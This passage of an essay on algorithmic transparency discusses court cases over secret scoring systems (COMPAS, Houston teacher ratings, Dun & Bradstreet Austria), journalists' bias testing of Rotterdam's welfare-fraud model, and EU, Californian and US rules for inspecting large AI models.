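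The justices did bar judges from using COMPAS scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community. Reports that include the scores must also warn judges that the method is secret, that nobody has yet validated it on people in Wisconsin, that some studies suggest it may rate minority offenders too high, and that it needs regular updating.

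Loomis's case gives little reason to expect much from warnings. His report already stated that risk scores were "not intended to determine the severity of the sentence". The prosecutor asked the judge to use them for that anyway, and the judge cited them when he refused probation. And a judge who reads that scores may be too high for minority defendants can't correct them without knowing by how much.

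Ten months later, a federal court in Texas considered a secret score for schoolteachers. From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers partly with software from the company SAS. Roughly, the software compared the improvement in a teacher's students' test results with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of the difference's uncertainty. Teachers who scored below −2 went into the lowest of five bands. If the standard error is 1.5 points, a teacher whose students improve by 2.9 points less than the average scores −1.93 and stays out of the lowest band, but a shortfall of 3.1 points gives a score of −2.07 and puts the teacher in it. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

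SAS would not show its calculations even to the district, which never checked the scores. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce the scores, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher had. Each score depended on other teachers' data, so one mistake could affect everyone's score. The district told teachers that it would not promptly correct an individual wrong score, because it would have to pay SAS to repeat the analysis for the whole district.

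In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (S.D. Tex. 2017), the judge found that teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores. He relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests when the laboratory's urine samples were no longer available. The controllers knew the laboratory's general methods and had questioned its director, but an appeals court still ruled that they should have been able to test the samples themselves. The Houston judge did not order SAS to reveal anything. He wrote that if a public employer's secret algorithm prevents a fair hearing, the remedy is to overturn the employer's policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact".

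The teachers' victory was limited, because the judge let only this claim go to trial. He dismissed the others, including the claim that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching, and noted that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". The district settled later that year, as American School & University reported in *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method*. The American Federation of Teachers, the plaintiffs' national union, said that in practice the settlement ended dismissals based on such scores in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. No appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning, so other courts don't have to follow it.

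The courts disagreed about what it takes to check a score. The Wisconsin justices thought it was enough that Loomis could check the inputs. The Houston judge wanted teachers to be able to repeat the calculation, which Loomis could not have done either. The courts also disagreed about how much the scores influenced decisions. The Wisconsin justices accepted that other evidence supported the sentence, while the Houston judge did not believe a hearing officer would ignore the score the district used to define an ineffective teacher.

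Nobody found out whether Loomis's score or any teacher's score was right. The teachers still got most of what they wanted, because the ruling in their case made the employer, which had chosen to use a secret score, bear the consequences of the secrecy, while in Wisconsin the defendant bore them.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified in court papers as CK, after an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, and the company replied that its method was a trade secret.

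Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and it showed her a score suggesting that her credit was very good. Either the phone company had acted on a different assessment or the explanation was wrong. CK won a final judgment in October 2019, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already told her enough, so she went back to court. An expert appointed by that court wanted the company to disclose its formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and a list of other scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check the explanation.

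The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, what the law required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the judges held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company "actually applied" to their data. A complicated formula is not an adequate explanation because most people could not understand it, but a company must still explain its system, however complex it is. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. The mortgage bank could do that for Applicant B without publishing its decision tree.

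A company can still object that a full explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data. It must then give the disputed information to a court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the judges ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exception. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarizes both parts of the ruling in one page.

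Under this arrangement a judge could have examined COMPAS's weights in private, which neither Loomis nor the judge who sentenced him could do. That improves on the American cases, but the right covers only decisions that are fully automated and significantly affect someone, so a company may try to avoid it by having an employee approve each result. The Vienna court also had to decide what CK should receive. She obtained the ruling more than five years after her final judgment, and few people would pursue a €10 phone contract for that long.

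### Rotterdam's welfare model

*Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how journalists obtained an entire model used by the city of Rotterdam and tested how it treated thousands of people. From 2017 to 2021, the city used the model, which the consulting firm Accenture had helped to build, to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for breaking the rules. The model took in 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, sex, languages and caseworkers' comments on appearance, and combined the results of 500 small decision trees into a score between 0 and 1. In an average year, the city investigated the 1,000 or so people with the highest scores.

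The journalists sent requests to governments across Europe and spent nearly two years getting what they needed. Only Rotterdam handed over the trained model as well as its code. The city withheld the training data to protect people's privacy and sent charts summarising it instead. But the web page that displayed the charts also contained the actual records, without names or addresses, which the city later confirmed was a mistake. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, notes that most municipalities are less forthcoming than Rotterdam.

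Braun and colleagues counted a person as high risk if her score would have been in the top tenth of the training data. They first checked whether two groups, such as women and men, were equally likely to be high risk:

P(high risk | woman) = P(high risk | man)

A difference here might not be due to sex itself, since the women in the data might, for example, be younger. The journalists therefore ran a second test. They made two copies of the records, changed everyone to a woman in one and to a man in the other, and ran both through the model. It rated about 11.3% of people as high risk in the all-women copy and 9.0% in the all-men copy, so being a woman made a person about 1.25 times as likely to be flagged.

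The two tests can give quite different results. Parents were rated high risk about 1.7 times as often as their share of the records would suggest. When the journalists changed every record to show one child and left everything else the same, the figure was only 1.09. Most of the difference came from other things more common among parents, such as having been in a relationship.

Language mattered more. Changing people's Dutch from good to poor made them about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged. The journalists also changed several characteristics at once. When they described everyone as a migrant mother, more than 26% were rated high risk, over five times as many as when they described everyone as a single Dutch man.

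Age was the most important input, and younger people got higher scores, which marked them as more suspicious. Yet the training records included only 52 people under 27, when a representative set of that size would have had about 880.

By the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50% better than choosing people at random. Random checks had found some irregularity, which could be an honest mistake, in about 21% of cases. If the model found them one and a half times as often, about 315 of every 1,000 people it selected would have had an irregularity, and the other 685 would have been investigated despite having none.

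Braun and colleagues point out that they could not show that the model was wrong about any group, because they didn't have the results of past investigations and couldn't check whether young people or mothers broke the rules more often. They also had to use the training records, which were not typical of the city's welfare recipients, although invented records gave mostly similar results.

These were all black-box tests, so nobody had to interpret the 500 trees. But the journalists needed the model file to run them, because no welfare recipient could have submitted thousands of imaginary versions of herself to the city. They also needed the leaked records to make the imaginary people realistic. The code revealed one thing that testing could not have, a script for checking whether the model singled out people by sex, age, district or relationship status. The city confirmed that it had not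 used the script.

In 2021 the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, warned in *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology") that the algorithm could produce biased results. The city paused the model that year, after the auditors' criticism, according to the story by WIRED and Lighthouse Reports on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website. The journalists could not have prompted the pause, because they did not receive the trained model until autumn 2022 and published in March 2023.

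The city had also tried to repair the model by changing its inputs four times. It then worked on a replacement but gave up because it could not rule out bias linked to nationality or origin, according to *Re-examining benefit recipients* on the Algorithm Register, a Dutch government website that describes public algorithms. A second investigation on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website reports that Amsterdam's officials followed the recommended practices for fair algorithms, tested their own model on real applications, and found that it was still neither fair nor effective. In both cities, the people who checked the model and could stop its use either worked for the city or had its attention.

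The journalists did give the public numbers that it would not otherwise have had. Those numbers matter because a resident who relied on the Dutch register would have had no reason to doubt its entry for the Rotterdam model. According to that entry, the algorithm did not use information that could lead directly to discrimination, "such as nationality, age or health status", but age was the most important input in the version that Braun and colleagues tested. The entry may describe another year's version, or the automatic translation into English may be at fault.

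### What regulators can demand from the largest developers

Rotterdam shared its model voluntarily, but the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission compel companies that make general-purpose models to open them to inspection. The Commission can demand a company's technical documents and test results. If these aren't enough, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For that evaluation, it can require access to the model through the company's interface, or to the source code. Officials and experts must keep any trade secrets they see confidential. The public gets much less, mainly a summary of the content used to train the model.

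Companies have had duties under this part of the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, and companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. As of December 2026, the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months. These powers give it the right to see evidence that a company would rather not show, a right METR doesn't have at Anthropic. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

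California took a different approach in SB 53, which came into force in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on their assessments when they release a new model. They also have to summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers.

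SB 53 lets a company redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the full version for five years, which lets an investigator compare the two versions later, as METR did with Anthropic's risk reports. But the law gives state officials no general right to examine a model, so they need some other reason to suspect that a published statement is false. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while the EU's maximum for a company with $30 billion in revenue would be $900 million.

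*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law as a way to gather evidence while AI changes too quickly for detailed rules. The companies, which have most of the expertise, decide how to manage the risks and disclose their evidence, and government bodies check their claims. The law already relies on trust in the companies, but much of the ability to verify their claims is still missing. *Trust but Verify* says California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

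New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Illinois's SB 315 will bring in outside auditors from 2028, so there are no audits under the law to judge yet. Auditors could help with the problem of suspicion because they can look for broken promises before anyone complains. How much they find will depend on who chooses them and whether they see the unredacted documents and the systems described in them, or only the company's account. Anthropic faces the same difficulty over choice with evaluators it selects and pays.

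### A review with secret rules

The American federal government has a framework for reviewing powerful models before their release, but the public can't read it. It follows from an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials finished it by 1 August and showed it to selected technology companies, generally leaving out smaller developers and those that publish their models. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework.

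Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October. Nobody outside the selected group could tell which models it covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The framework is officially voluntary, but Conner calls it a "de facto" licensing system. If he is right, a small company may need the government's approval under rules it has never seen.

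There are good reasons to keep parts of such a review secret, such as the test questions and any detailed findings that could help attackers. But they don't justify hiding which models need a review, who carries it out, or what happens when a model fails. Secret rules also fail Lazar's publicity requirement, because outsiders can't tell a careful review from a favour to the companies that saw the framework first.

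### What a public score can do

Outsiders without legal powers can still compare what companies choose to publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index does this with 100 yes/no indicators about how a company builds its model, what the model can do, and how people use it. The average score in the December 2025 edition was about 40 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

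The average had risen from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, so it fell almost as far as it had risen. Not all of the fall reflects greater secrecy, because the 2025 edition added tougher indicators, such as ones on how companies acquire data and monitor use, and scored companies such as DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The earlier rise may also partly reflect a change in method, because in 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit information directly. Still, companies disclosed new facts when researchers asked and published the answers, which is evidence that public comparison can have an effect. The effect may not last, since the index didn't oblige companies to keep disclosing.

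A score also can't show that a disclosure is true, or that anybody used it. A company with a score of 14 can carry on as before unless someone acts on the score. For example, a hospital could refuse to buy from a developer that won't describe its training data, or a legislator could turn an indicator into a legal duty.

### Who could act on what they saw

In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that seeing inside a system does not by itself give anyone the power to change it. If people learn about a harm and nothing happens, transparency may only make them more cynical. The legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute goes further in a 2021 article on "transparency washing", accusing technology companies of promoting disclosure and fair procedures to distract from how much power they have and how they use it.

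The court cases support Ananny and Crawford on the importance of power. Loomis saw his inputs and scores but could change nothing. The Houston teachers saw almost nothing of the algorithm, but they had a court that could stop their employer from using it. CK had a final judgment, but for years it was not enough because the office responsible for enforcing it sided with the company.

But the power to stop or correct a system is also limited without inspection. The Houston court could stop dismissals based on the scores, but nobody could identify the teachers whose scores had been wrong. In CK's case, a judge can order a correction after comparing the company's explanation with its actual method, but without access to that method can only choose whom to believe. Rotterdam's officials could have stopped their model at any time, but they used the model for four years before checks gave them a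 reason to stop.

Even a body with both power and access may not make much use of them. In 2021 two of Rotterdam's data analysts explained the model to city council members, who could have demanded changes. Using a table of twelve apples, they showed how a few rules could sort apples to sell from apples to turn into applesauce. This was a fair introduction to decision trees, but a councillor could not have learned from it whether the model treated young mothers worse than other people.

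The charge of transparency washing can fit a public register entry or a safety framework, because the organisation writes the description itself and readers can't compare it with the system. It doesn't fit Rotterdam's release of its model, which gave critics the means to embarrass the city. Self-written descriptions don't prove bad faith, and they can become useful once someone has the authority to check them. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a published framework at least gives California's attorney general statements to hold a company to. A company that misleads readers in a voluntary disclosure usually risks only its reputation.

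Ananny and Crawford also recommend examining the people and institutions around an algorithm as well as the algorithm itself. Rotterdam is a good example of why. A high score there led to an interview or sometimes a home visit. Braun and colleagues write that investigators reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes on these visits. In the story on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website, one woman brought the wrong bank statements to a meeting and refused to log in to her account in front of officials. They suspended her benefits until she sent the right statements two days later. A perfectly fair model would have changed who was investigated, but the city would still have had to decide how its investigators should treat people.
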